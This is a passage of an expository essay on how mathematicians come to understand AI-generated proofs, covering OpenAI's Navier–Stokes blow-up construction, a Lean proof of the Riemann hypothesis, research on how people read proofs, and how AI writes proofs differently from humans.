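If τ is the time left before the blow-up, the radius of the vortex's core is proportional to τ^(1/2), its height to τ^(1/2−h) and its highest speed to τ^(−1/2−h), where h is a fixed positive number below 1/100. If h is 1/200 and the time left falls to a millionth of its earlier value, the radius falls to a thousandth and the height to about 1/930, while the speed grows about 1,070 times. The core's energy, which is proportional to volume times speed squared, falls to about 1/810. The speed therefore grows without limit while the core's energy goes to zero. The core becomes more slender very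 slowly, although OpenAI's announcement compares the lengthening vortex to spaghetti. In this example, the ratio of height to radius rises by only about 7%.

Far from the axis, the fluid only circles, more slowly the farther out it is, and this flow satisfies the equations exactly with no external force. The core also satisfies them, apart from small errors. In the ring-shaped region between them, where one flow changes into the other, the terms of the equations don't cancel. The force needed to make up the difference grows without limit as τ goes to zero, so the vortex alone does not prove the theorem.

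### How ripples can push a fluid

OpenAI's solution is to fill the ring with ripples, which the paper calls pulses. The velocity in a ripple averages to zero around the ring, but the ripple can still move momentum from one place to another. In the following simple example with invented numbers, "extra spin" means speed around the axis above the local average.

| Part of the ring | Outward speed | Extra spin | Product |
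|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Second half | −1 | −3 | 3 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Fluid with too much spin moves out in the first half, and fluid with too little spin moves in during the second. Both movements increase the spin farther out, so the average of the products is positive even though the other two averages are zero. If this transport is stronger in some places than in others, it acts on the fluid like a force, which is how OpenAI's pulses supply the force that the ring was missing.

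An exponentially small force is enough to start each pulse. The pulse then grows by taking energy from the surrounding flow, which it can do because neighbouring layers of fluid move at different speeds. The same difference in speed gradually squeezes the pulse into a finer pattern, which viscosity damps more strongly. The pulse therefore peaks and dies away without a large force to stop it.

There is a catch, which explains a good deal of the paper. The pulses have to transport both spin and vertical momentum, in the right amounts. The construction uses two families of pulses, and each family carries the two quantities in its own ratio. Suppose that, at strength 1, the first family carries 2 units of spin and 1 of vertical momentum, while the second carries 1 and 2. Transport depends on the square of a pulse's strength. To supply 4 units of spin and 5 of vertical momentum, you can use the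 first family at strength 1 and the second at strength √2:

```
1·(2, 1) + 2·(1, 2) = (4, 5)
```

But you can't supply 1 and −1, because that would take (2, 1) minus (1, 2), and no real strength has a square of −1. So the vortex must have a shape for which the pulses can always provide the missing transport. This requirement appears in the paper as the "admissible stress cone", and it is hard for a newcomer to tell from that name how simple the reason for it is.

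Smaller errors remain after the pulses are in place, and correcting them can require transport in any direction. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, Lei and Ren (2026) explain how to do this by adding small pulses that match the existing ones, which amounts to adjusting the existing pulses' strengths up or down. Lowering a strength from 1 to 0.99, for example, changes its square by −0.0199, which is a correction of −0.02 plus a leftover of 0.0001. This makes negative corrections possible, and the leftover is much smaller than the correction. Other steps in each round create errors of their own, but the total is smaller after a full round than before it. Repeating the process leaves a force that is smooth up to the blow-up and beyond it.

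Specialists will recognise part of this from convex integration, a technique that Camillo De Lellis and László Székelyhidi developed for fluids without viscosity. Convex integration also adds ripples whose averaged products supply missing transport. In 2019 Buckmaster and Vlad Vicol used it to show that the Navier–Stokes equations can have more than one weak solution with the same starting point. Weak solutions may be too rough to have ordinary derivatives.

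The main difference is that convex integration gives mathematicians more freedom. They can largely design the ripples to produce whatever transport they need, whereas in OpenAI's construction the vortex determines how a pulse develops, so only some combinations are possible. The vortex also determines when a pulse is strong, while some convex integration proofs set the timing by hand. The flow in OpenAI's construction is also smooth until it blows up.

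### Using the proof before checking it

The first published sign that people were learning from the proof came on 17 September, nine days after its release. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, studied flows that share two features of the construction. The core is exactly symmetric about its axis, and the flow, averaged around the axis, changes no faster than the powers of τ above allow. They proved that such a flow can't blow up if the outside force is analytic.

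A function is analytic if, near each point, a power series gives its values. If an analytic function is zero throughout a small region, it is zero everywhere it is defined, as long as its domain is in one piece. A smooth function, which has derivatives of every order, can be zero in one region and nonzero in another. One example is the function that is 0 when x is 0 or less and e^(−1/x) when x is positive. OpenAI's force uses functions of this kind to start and stop things.

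The first half of the argument is short. If the force is analytic in space, the velocity is too, at every moment before the blow-up. Now suppose the whole flow is rotated about its axis and the original is subtracted. The difference is zero in the core, because the core is symmetric. Since the difference is analytic, it must then be zero everywhere, so the whole flow is symmetric. This rules out the pulses, which vary around the ring. The second half is harder. It zooms in on the place where the blow-up should occur and shows that a symmetric flow obeying these limits stays finite.

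A force of zero is analytic, so the theorem also covers a fluid with no outside force. Nobody can therefore get an unforced blow-up from OpenAI's design by reducing the force to zero without also giving up at least one of the two features. This limit matters to anyone hoping to adapt the construction, and it was not mentioned in the machine's paper.

Constantin and colleagues did not claim to have verified OpenAI's proof. They listed the statements they relied on, with their locations in the paper, and took most of their method from their own earlier work. They knew the construction by its properties, much as Buzzard's doctoral students know the objects of their field. So they used ideas from the proof on a new problem without following every step, which shows that the levels of learning need not come in order. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that the first two follow-up papers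 accepted the result as stated without checking it.

Other authors borrowed from the proof in smaller ways. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) restates the core of the construction and applies its variables to a different flow, between walls that let fluid through. *Local Reynolds number criteria for the regularity of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) compares the new blow-up with tests for whether a flow stays smooth. GPT Astra helped develop and check the arguments in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026), so it is harder to tell how much the human authors had learned. Someone could write papers like these knowing only the theorem and a few of its features, so they are weaker evidence of understanding than a full exposition would be.

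### A longer version that people can read

Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, of Fudan University in Shanghai, did the rewriting that Gómez-Serrano had asked for. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) came out in September and builds the vortex. The second part followed in November and deals with the pulses. Together they run to more than 280 pages, compared with 166 for OpenAI's original. The versions of Perelman's papers on the Poincaré conjecture that were written for readers were also much longer than the originals.

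Lei and Ren claim no original mathematics, but they added a simplified model of the core, with linear equations, to explain why certain choices work. OpenAI's paper first uses the pulses to supply the largest part of the missing transport, while Lei and Ren match all of it at once. They also work out the symmetric part of the pressure only once in each round of corrections, at the end, while OpenAI's paper also does so at intermediate points. People can rarely improve an argument in this way unless they know what each part of it is for.

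The division of the proof is also useful for teaching. The second part begins with a list of six properties of the vortex and uses nothing else about it, so a reader can start there and take the first part on trust.

Most of the length is in the first part, which builds the vortex in about 180 pages. Lei and Ren assemble it from about a dozen zones between the axis and the outer flow. Five totals, one of them related to the fluid's spin, must have the right values, or the imbalance will spread beyond the ring. Whenever they change the flow in one zone, they have to restore all five totals in another. Readers need these pages to be sure that such a vortex exists, but they can learn how the blow-up works without reading them first.

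The Lean code does not certify Lei and Ren's version of the proof. The code already differs in places from OpenAI's own paper, and Lei and Ren have changed some of the steps again. Their readers can be confident that the theorem is true, but the new text needs refereeing, as any paper does.

### How many people know it now?

In late October, about seven weeks after the release, Scott Armstrong, a mathematician who works on differential equations, reported that several groups of experts broadly understood the proof's ideas. His report is one person's impression rather than a test, but Lei and Ren's papers support it.

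Nobody has counted the people at each level of learning, so these numbers are guesses. Lei and Ren are the most likely to have followed every step, at least of their own version, and a handful of others may have too. If each of Armstrong's groups has a few members, perhaps a few dozen people know the plan and the key ideas. Constantin and colleagues have used features of the construction to prove something new. A harder test would be using the pulses to produce a blow-up in different equations, which Lei and Ren do not attempt.

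Seven weeks is quick compared with the three years or more that experts needed for Perelman's proof. The Lean check may have helped, since readers could look for the ideas without worrying about whether the proof was correct. The proof also uses methods that specialists already knew. OpenAI's paper cites earlier work on waves in moving fluids and on ripples that supply transport, so experts mainly had to learn how the proof combines these ideas.

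### A proof with somebody to explain it

Alpöge and Buckmaster's September papers also relied heavily on AI. They prove that smooth outside forces can cause blow-ups in related equations, including the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* describes the release as rough drafts of three papers, totaling about 245 pages. Buckmaster admitted that they were not very well written but said the introduction had all the key ideas.

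Gamburd recounts that Tao learned the main ideas from Buckmaster in a half-hour telephone call. The method builds on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. It adds ever finer layers of ripples, and the existing flow amplifies each new layer. In OpenAI's construction, by contrast, the vortex produces the infinite speed, and the ripples only supply the transport that the vortex lacks.

In half an hour on the call, Tao learned the main ideas of Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof, but not the details. This doesn't show that their proof is easier than OpenAI's, since Tao is an exceptional listener who has worked on blow-ups himself. Their written drafts were long, hurried and full of AI-generated work, much like OpenAI's paper, but Tao could also question a person who understood the argument. Readers of OpenAI's paper had to wait until someone understood it well enough to answer their questions.

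On 20 November, the day of the Riemann announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a Navier–Stokes blow-up with no outside force. Hindustan Times reported that a file of numerical data needed to check a key step was missing, so nobody outside the team could yet check the result in full. The paper is less than half as long as OpenAI's, but its readers can't assume that the theorem is true. The theorem of Constantin and colleagues, which came from studying the machine proof, shows that an unforced blow-up must lack either the exactly symmetric core or the limits on the averaged flow, so readers can start by finding out which one this blow-up lacks.

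## Can the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis be learned?

Buckmaster and Alpöge's fluid paper was one of three AI-assisted results that came out on 20 November 2026. Torres reports that Terence Tao ranked them that day by how "digested" they were. A claimed blow-up for the Euler equations had a proof that people could read, and the Navier–Stokes paper was readable but incomplete. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was the least digested, because it existed only in Lean. It became somewhat more readable over the next two weeks, as people produced much shorter code, an outline in 15 steps and a six-page note on one part of the argument.

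### What the hypothesis says about the primes

Primes become rarer among larger numbers. A quarter of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but fewer than 8% of those up to a million. There are exactly 78,498 primes up to a million, while Carl Friedrich Gauss's method gives an estimate of about 78,627 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). The Riemann hypothesis is about how large such errors can become.

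The Riemann hypothesis is easiest to state with a weighted count called the von Mangoldt sum, which adds the natural logarithm of p for each prime p, and for each power of p, up to some limit X. Up to 10, the sum includes log 2 three times (for 2, 4 and 8), log 3 twice (for 3 and 9), and log 5 and log 7 once each, which makes 7.8. Up to 100 the total is 94.0, and up to 1,000 it is 996.7. The total stays close to X, and the hypothesis is that the difference is never much larger than √X.

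Bernhard Riemann studied this error through the zeta function. When s is greater than 1, the function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. This sum also equals a product with one factor for each prime, so it contains information about the primes. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers s = a + bi, where a is the real part. Each of its nontrivial zeros adds a wave to the weighted count, and the wave's height grows like X to the power of the zero's real part. If X is a trillion, a zero with real part ½ gives a wave on the scale of a million, and a zero with real part ¾ gives one on the scale of a billion. The zeros lie symmetrically on either side of ½, so the error is smallest if they all have real part exactly ½. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) mentions a database of more than 103 billion nontrivial zeros, all with real part ½. But there are infinitely many zeros,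 so no database can prove that this is true of all of them.

Alpöge's proof also covers a generalised hypothesis, about relatives of the zeta function called Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians can use these functions to count primes by their last digit, for example. Of the primes below 1,000, 40 end in 1, 42 in 3, 46 in 7 and 38 in 9, and the generalised hypothesis limits how uneven such counts can get. As unwire.hk points out, the proof does not cover wider families of L-functions, which have their own hypotheses.

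### A four-page note and a joke

Alpöge released a four-page note and 14 compressed archives of Lean code, but no paper. The code is 17,374,215 lines long, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Alpöge wrote in the note that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that posting such "slop" would be inappropriate.

Three days later he admitted on X that the page count was a joke, and apologised. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) still gave the figure as fact in December. Printing the code at 70 lines a page would take about that many pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real paper at 60,000 pages, but Alpöge has not published one, so nobody else can check that number. At five pages a day, the slow reading rate used earlier for human proofs,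 60,000 pages would take 48 working years.

### An argument borrowed from polynomials

The newsletter thezvi reproduces much of the note, in which Alpöge says the proof descends from an argument by the Russian number theorist Sergei Stepanov. In 1969 Stepanov gave an elementary proof of a version of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, which are number systems built from polynomials. André Weil had proved that version in the 1940s using much more advanced methods.

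In this setting, the hypothesis limits how many solutions an equation can have. Take y² = x³ + 1, and keep only the remainder when you divide by 7, so that 3 × 3 = 2. Each of the seven possible values of x gives two values of y, one or none, so you might expect about seven solutions, but there are 11. For equations of this kind and any prime p ≥ 7, the number of solutions differs from p by at most 2√p. For p = 7, that limit is about 5.3, and the difference here is 4.

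Stepanov's idea was to build a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and then use the fact that a polynomial has at most as many zeros as its degree. Repeated zeros count each time, so (x − 3)² has the zero 3 twice. If a polynomial of degree 100 has each of its zeros ten times, it has at most ten different zeros. The number of solutions is therefore at most the degree divided by the number of repeats, called the multiplicity.

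Adding repeats helps only up to a point, because building them in raises the degree. If we ignore constants, a multiplicity of m gives a bound that is too high by about m + p/m. This excess is smallest when m is about √p, where it is about 2√p. For example, when p is about 10,000, the excess is about 200 for m = 100, but about 1,010 for m = 10 or m = 1,000.

You can give a polynomial a repeated zero by making its derivative zero at the same place. The argument fails here for ordinary primes because whole numbers have no derivatives, but they do have repeated factors. For example, 81 is divisible by 3 four times over, and any nonzero multiple of 81 must be at least 81 in absolute value. Divisibility and size can therefore take the place of repeated zeros and degree. According to Root.cz, one of the central ideas in Michael Rubinstein's outline of the proof is a similar conflict between how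 divisible certain objects are and how large they can be.

Alpöge and Claude got the missing multiplicity from theta lifts. A theta function is a sum whose exponents are squares, such as 1 + 2q + 2q⁴ + 2q⁹ + …. If you multiply this one by itself, the coefficient of q⁵ is 8, the number of ways to write 5 as a sum of two squares when order and signs count. Theta functions also have many hidden symmetries, and number theorists call functions with symmetries like these automorphic forms. A theta lift turns one automorphic form into another. You multiply the first form by a theta function with two sets of variables and average over one set, which leaves a form in the other set. You can then lift the result again to build a chain.

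Each lift in the chain imitates one more repeat of a zero. For a von Mangoldt sum up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, so a sum up to a million needs 1,000 of them. Alpöge expected this one line to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but he added, "what else could it be?" He may have been thinking of the trade-off in Stepanov's argument, which makes √X a natural length to try.

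This much of the plan is easy to learn, but it leaves out how a lift produces the right kind of divisibility and how 1,000 lifts in a row avoid making everything too large. Most of the mathematics is presumably there. Torres reports that Tao, on a first look, saw in the proof much of arithmetic geometry and the Langlands programme, a network of theorems and conjectures that connects number theory with automorphic forms. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

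### What its author understands

Alpöge chose the direction of the research. He had found a way to combine two ideas in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude towards a similar situation in the real problem. He says that Claude then made tens of suggestions as striking as the √X chain. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

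According to HeadTopics, serious work on the proof began on 6 October, the main breakthrough came on 15 November, and the generalised hypothesis followed a day later. Alpöge admits that the proof uses methods from outside his field that he does not fully understand. MeteoWeb reports that he had to catch up with Claude's steps before he could teach them in seminars. So he knows the plan and many of the ideas, but has not followed every step. Wiles and Perelman had followed every step of their own proofs before other mathematicians began to read them.

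Tao has noted that the proof at least has a human author to consult, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. That's an advantage over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, whose first readers had nobody to ask. But the author, Alpöge, may not be able to help much with the methods he hasn't mastered.

### How much of the length is necessary?

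Very little of the code was necessary. Techno-Science reports that Luke Sernau and his colleagues used Claude again to produce their compact version of about 76,000 lines, which they published alongside a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. Both prove the same five main theorems as the original, including the Riemann hypothesis and its generalised form. Rubinstein finished checking the compact version on 26 November, and Andrew Sutherland's separate checks also went well.

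The compact version is about 230 times shorter than the original. Some of what Sernau's team cut may have been boilerplate, the repetitive code that programs generate automatically. In its formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic (2026) counts about 10.5 million lines without boilerplate, out of 13 million. If a fifth of the Riemann code was boilerplate too, the team still had to remove more than 99% of the rest. Alpöge has acknowledged that his code contained many unnecessary developments, and wrote on X, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". The 17 million lines therefore mostly reflect how Claude happened to reach the theorem rather than how deep the theorem is.

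The table gives rough reading times for the versions of the proof, including three in ordinary prose, assuming as before that a person reads one line of code a minute or five pages of prose a day.

| Version | Length | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 17.4 million lines | 145 years |
| Readable code | About 300,000 lines | 2½ years |
| Compact code | About 76,000 lines | 8 months |
| Longest prose version | 1,687 pages | 16 months |
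| Bartosz Naskręcki's prose version | 1,155 pages | 11 months |
| Rubinstein's draft, incomplete | 265 pages | 11 weeks |

The readable version is four times as long as the compact code, but it's quicker to understand if each compact line takes a reader more than four times as long as a readable one.

The compact code can also be used to estimate roughly how long a conventional paper might be. Buzzard's estimate that formalising a paper makes it about four times longer is equivalent to 200 lines of Lean per printed page. At that rate, 76,000 lines correspond to 380 pages. The real figure could be higher because compressed code contains more per line, and the two full-length prose versions are three or four times as long. Either way, the length is within the range of proofs that people have learned. As with Wiles's 129 pages, though, a reader would have to know the background first. Both shorter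 versions of the code can also use a great deal of standard mathematics from Mathlib.

### Outlines and write-ups

Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has probably done the most to explain the argument. His 15-step outline connects the primes with theta functions and with elliptic curves, which are curves given by equations such as y² = x³ + 1. The relevant curves have extra symmetries, known as complex multiplication. For example, the equation y² = x³ − x still holds if you replace x with −x and y with iy.

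According to Understanding AI, Tao said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. Rubinstein's outline suggests that the proof makes such a connection. That should make it easier to learn, because number theorists already know the separate areas, much as fluid specialists already knew about ripples before they read OpenAI's proof.

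The outline is much more complete than the details. Rubinstein's account, written with the help of three AI systems (Claude, Codex and Gemini), still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results in its 22 November version. The two longer write-ups, by Naskręcki and by the rh-lean-roadmap project, cover the whole argument and connect it to the code, but still needed independent review at the start of December.

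On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, posted *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, a six-page note that she wrote with help from ChatGPT. MeteoWeb describes its main result, the "fourth-power criterion". Holtz begins with a weighted count of certain "inert" primes, which stay prime in a larger number system. Among the numbers a + bi, for example, 7 is inert, but 5 is not because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). She looks at the count only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. She multiplies its value at j⁴ by 4j³, which is roughly the distance to the next fourth power, and adds up the results. (When j is 100, that distance is 4,060,401 and 4j³ is 4,000,000.)

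Holtz proves that if this total stays below a certain limit, the Riemann hypothesis is true. A zero with the wrong real part would add a wave whose peaks would eventually exceed the limit. Because every wave has peaks, she needs only an upper limit, not a lower one.

Holtz doesn't prove that the total stays below the limit, which is the hard part and still depends on the Lean proof. Number theorists have known for decades of many other statements that would imply the Riemann hypothesis, but could not prove any of them. A reader of her six pages learns why this bound would imply the hypothesis, but very little about how to prove the bound.

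Axiom Math may already have used the method on a new problem. On 29 November it announced an extension to some Dedekind zeta functions, which do for larger number systems what the zeta function does for the whole numbers. An independent check found that the code compiled, but the code assumes three outside theorems as axioms, and at the start of December people still had to confirm that it stated them correctly. Even if the extension is correct, an AI may have adapted the method, so the extension wouldn't show that a person has learned it.

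### How long might understanding take?

In the first few days, mathematicians were confident that the proof was correct but clear that they did not understand it. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that no human understood it yet (reported in ENTER.CO, *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*). Buzzard said, "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Both comments came before the shorter code.

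Alpöge predicted that others would simplify the argument massively, "likely immediately". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected distilling its ideas to take years. So far both predictions look reasonable. Shortening the code took five days, but nobody has yet produced an account that a doctoral student could learn in a year, and the 15-step outline is far from one. Forecasts in this area deserve some caution, since about five weeks before the announcement Tao had suggested that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come around 2050.

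James Maynard, the Oxford number theorist, thinks the effort could be well worth it. He told Nature that the proof, once people understand it properly, could be among "the absolute pinnacles of mathematical results". IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he was "super excited" about the result but thought AI's role in it "slightly unsatisfying".

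The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede deny that there is a proof, arguing in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (2026) that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that it has to give them insight. Oddly, this definition implies that the code could become a proof without a single character changing, if Rubinstein or someone else finishes explaining it. It seems simpler to say that the code already proves the theorem and that people still lack an explanation.

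### Masullo's 940 pages

Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis shows that prose written for people can have gaps too. Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on it for almost 12 years, and his approach is completely different from Alpöge's. Off the Kuff reports that Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, thought the draft credible and without major gaps, but other readers found problems within hours of its release.

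Ravi Vakil, who posted Masullo's draft, had meant to wait another year, and Masullo said it was "in no way in a state that is fit for submission or dissemination". Anyone who starts learning the proof now risks spending months on a section that Masullo later has to replace, even though the Lean proof shows that the hypothesis is true.

The prose versions of Alpöge's proof carry a similar risk, since Lean hasn't checked them. But if a passage looks wrong, a reader can check the corresponding code in the certified proof. A reader who gets stuck in Masullo's draft has to ask him or try to repair the argument.

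## Can machine proofs be rewritten so that people can learn them?

AI has already helped turn the Riemann code into more than a thousand pages of ordinary mathematical prose. How much people can learn from such a text depends partly on how they read. Researchers in mathematics education have studied how people read proofs that fit on a page.

### How experts and beginners read

Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of 18 first-year students and 12 mathematicians at Loughborough University as they judged whether six short arguments were valid. Both groups spent about six minutes in total on the formulae. The mathematicians spent longer on the words in between, which usually explain the logic, so formulae took up 45% of their time and 55% of the students'. The mathematicians' eyes also jumped between lines about 79 times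 per proof, compared with 53 for the students. Most of the extra jumps went back and forth between neighbouring lines, probably because the mathematicians were looking for the unstated reason that connects each line to the next.

One of the six arguments relied on the claim that any number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. This is false, since 9 leaves remainder 1 and its only prime factor is 3. All the mathematicians rejected the argument, but only 55% of the students did. The mathematicians split six to six on another argument, about the number e, and some of the doubters said it wasn't clear which definitions the author was assuming.

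Students can learn to read proofs more like mathematicians do. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis, in *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, gave half of a group of 76 mathematics students about 20 minutes of training in looking for the key idea in each line of a proof and explaining the line to themselves using earlier lines or things they already knew. The other half read about the history of right-angled triangles. Everyone then studied a proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, and answered questions with the proof still in front of them. The trained students averaged 18.2 out of 28, and the others 14.2. The trained students also gave twice as many real explanations as the others when asked to comment aloud on each line.

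The difference in scores was 0.95 standard deviations, which is very large for such a short lesson. In a second experiment, with 28 students, the trained group again did better, and their eyes moved between lines more often. In a third, with 107 students in ordinary lectures, the benefit was only 0.41 standard deviations, and 0.35 on a different proof 20 days later.

The result from the lectures needs the most caution. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, which pools many experiments, found clear gains immediately after the training but much less evidence of gains in classrooms or after a delay. *No Causal Self‐Explanation Effect for Factual Knowledge* (2026) found no benefit among 208 people learning facts. That finding may not apply to proofs, because readers can look for the reason behind almost every line of a proof but behind few items in a list of facts.

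### When someone else does the explaining

A writer can also change the proof instead of training the reader. In 1983 Uri Leron proposed putting the main ideas at the top and the details underneath. Here is the proof about primes with remainder 3, laid out this way.

```
Infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4.

  Suppose there are only finitely many: 3, p₂, ..., pₙ.
  Let M = 4·p₂·...·pₙ + 3, which leaves remainder 3.

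    A. None of the primes on the list divides M.
         3 does not divide 4·p₂·...·pₙ.
         p₂, ..., pₙ do not divide 3.

B. So every prime factor of M leaves remainder 1.
         M is odd, so its prime factors leave remainder 1 or 3.
         By A, none of them leaves remainder 3.

    C. So M leaves remainder 1, which is a contradiction.
         If two numbers leave remainder 1, so does their product.
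```

A reader can get the plan from the left-hand side and look further right for the reasons. Hodds and colleagues describe an experiment in which Evan Fuller and co-authors gave some students proofs in this top-down form and others the usual line-by-line version. Students who read the top-down version were better at picking out a good summary. They did slightly worse on other questions, such as why a particular step holds, but most of these differences were not statistically reliable. Many complained that the proofs "jumped around". The top-down layout therefore seems to help readers understand the plan of a proof, but may make it a little harder to follow every step.

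Adding explanations to a proof can hinder learning. At Loughborough, Alcock and a colleague developed "e-Proofs", which presented a proof on slides with arrows, highlighting and a recorded commentary. Students who used one later remembered less than students who had spent the same time with the plain text. The researchers who compared the groups suggested that e-Proofs may have reduced students' need to think the proof through themselves.

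All these experiments used short proofs, and most of the readers were undergraduates at one university. Experts seem to read longer texts the same way, though. *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* tracked experts' eyes as they read whole research papers and found no evidence of skimming, although 92% of the mathematicians who answered a survey by Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and Keith Weber (2014) said they often skim a proof in a good journal before reading it line by line. *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension* (Panse, Alcock and Inglis, 2018) found almost no difference between reading to check a proof and reading to understand it, so the results about checking probably apply to learning too.

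Whether the gains from training would carry over to very long proofs is much less clear. Readers can easily practise finding the reason for a line when that reason is in the line above or in school algebra. In a 1,000-page proof, the reason may be 600 pages back or in a theorem the reader has never studied, and a 20-minute lesson cannot make up for that.

### Three models prove Euclid again

Machine proofs may also read differently from human ones. For *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked three AI models to prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, then compared the results with Thomas Heath's English translation of Euclid. Each model could use Euclid's definitions, basic assumptions and earlier propositions, but did not see his proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the whole book three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once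 each.

For each proposition, they measured the overlap between two proofs by dividing the number of results both cite by the number that at least one cites. If one proof cites A, B and C and another cites B, C and D, the overlap is 2 out of 4, or 0.5. The average overlap was about 0.68 between the three Opus runs, but only about 0.37 between Opus and Heath's text.

The models built more of each proof from scratch. About 40% of the citations in the Opus proofs were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% in Heath's text. Even when the researchers counted only citations of earlier propositions, the models tended to cite ones from further back. Their proofs were also longer, averaging 568 words for Opus, 702 for Fable and 375 for Astra, against 314 for Heath.

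Proposition 18 of Book V is an extreme case, since the two proofs have no citations in common. It says that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. For example, 6 : 2 equals 9 : 3, and 8 : 2 equals 12 : 3. Euclid argues by contradiction from three earlier propositions. The AI proof goes back to the definition of equal ratios, according to which a : b equals c : d if, for all whole numbers m and n, ma is greater than nb exactly when mc is greater than nd, and likewise for "equal to" and "less than". A direct argument from the definition goes roughly like this:

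```
    m(a + b) is greater than nb
exactly when    ma is greater than (n − m)b
exactly when    mc is greater than (n − m)d      (because a : b = c : d)
exactly when    m(c + d) is greater than nd
```

This covers the case where n is greater than m. Otherwise, the first and last statements are both true anyway. The "equal to" and "less than" cases work the same way.

The direct argument is hard to call worse than Euclid's proof. Editors have long pointed out that Euclid assumes without proof that a quantity exists in the right proportion to three others, and the direct argument doesn't need that assumption. Building from the ground up becomes a problem mainly in long proofs, where a reader has to follow the same kind of construction repeatedly when one citation would have been enough.

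The models usually kept to Euclid's argument. About 68% of the Opus proofs followed his route with more or less detail, 5% cited exactly the same results and 27% took a different route. In the proofs that took a different route, on average nearly half of the extra citations were to results that Euclid's own proof depends on indirectly. Two of the researchers reviewed the suspected errors and found that only 26 of the 1,395 Opus proofs were wrong. The model corrected them all on another try.

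The gap between 0.68 and 0.37 is less striking than it looks, because the higher figure compares three runs of one model, which one would expect to resemble each other more than they resemble a text from about 300 BC. Testing whether the style belongs to AI would also require measuring how much several human authors differ. Part of the gap between 40% and 13% arises because the models had to list everything they used, whereas Heath often leaves basic assumptions unstated.

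Li and colleagues also did not test whether people find the machine proofs harder to read. They suggest that distant citations may make a proof less readable. This guess is plausible, since the eye-tracking results show that experts mostly look for reasons in neighbouring lines. The style is hard to change by instruction, as Astra's citations barely changed when the researchers told it to prefer well-developed earlier propositions.

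Tao complains that machine prose is too smooth, a problem that citation counts can't measure. As an example of the opposite, he reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he had covered in notes as a frustrated young reader. By struggling through such papers, he came to understand how Bourgain thought, and he eventually sought them out. This fits the finding that readers learn more when they work out the explanations themselves. But Tao is one unusually successful reader, and others may have given up on Bourgain.

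### Shorter proofs and better ones

Length is the easiest thing to improve automatically. *Proofs and the tools they use* (Macbeth, April 2025) showed AI-written Lean proofs of competition problems next to versions that Macbeth had cleaned up by hand. Much of the AI code was irrelevant. The systems had learned to produce proofs that Lean accepts, and their training did not reward short or clear ones.

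One of her examples, from a 1987 American competition, asks for the value of 3x²y² if x and y are whole numbers, possibly negative, and y² + 3x²y² = 30x² + 517. Here is an invented long-winded solution, followed by one based on Macbeth's plan.

```
Before
1.  x² ≥ 0, y² ≥ 0, (x + y)² ≥ 0 and (x − y)² ≥ 0.
2.  From 1 and the equation, y² ≤ 517.
3.  From 2, y ≤ 22.
4.  From 2, y ≥ −22.
5.  If y = −22, then 1,422x² = 33, which is impossible.
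6.  If y = −21, then 1,293x² = 76, which is impossible.
    (43 more cases, of which only y = −7 and y = 7 work)

After
1.  The equation implies y² ≤ 517, so y is between −22 and 22.
2.  Try every case.
```

Of the four facts in line 1 of the long version, only x² ≥ 0 is needed, because if y² were 518 or more, the left side of the equation would be at least 518 + 1,554x², which is more than the right side. The short version leaves the cases to the computer and lets a reader see the plan quickly. When y is 7 or −7, x² is 4, so the answer is 3 × 4 × 49 = 588.

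But a reader of the short version still doesn't learn why 7 works. Rearranging the equation gives a better proof:

```
(3x² + 1)(y² − 10) = 507 = 3 · 13 · 13
```

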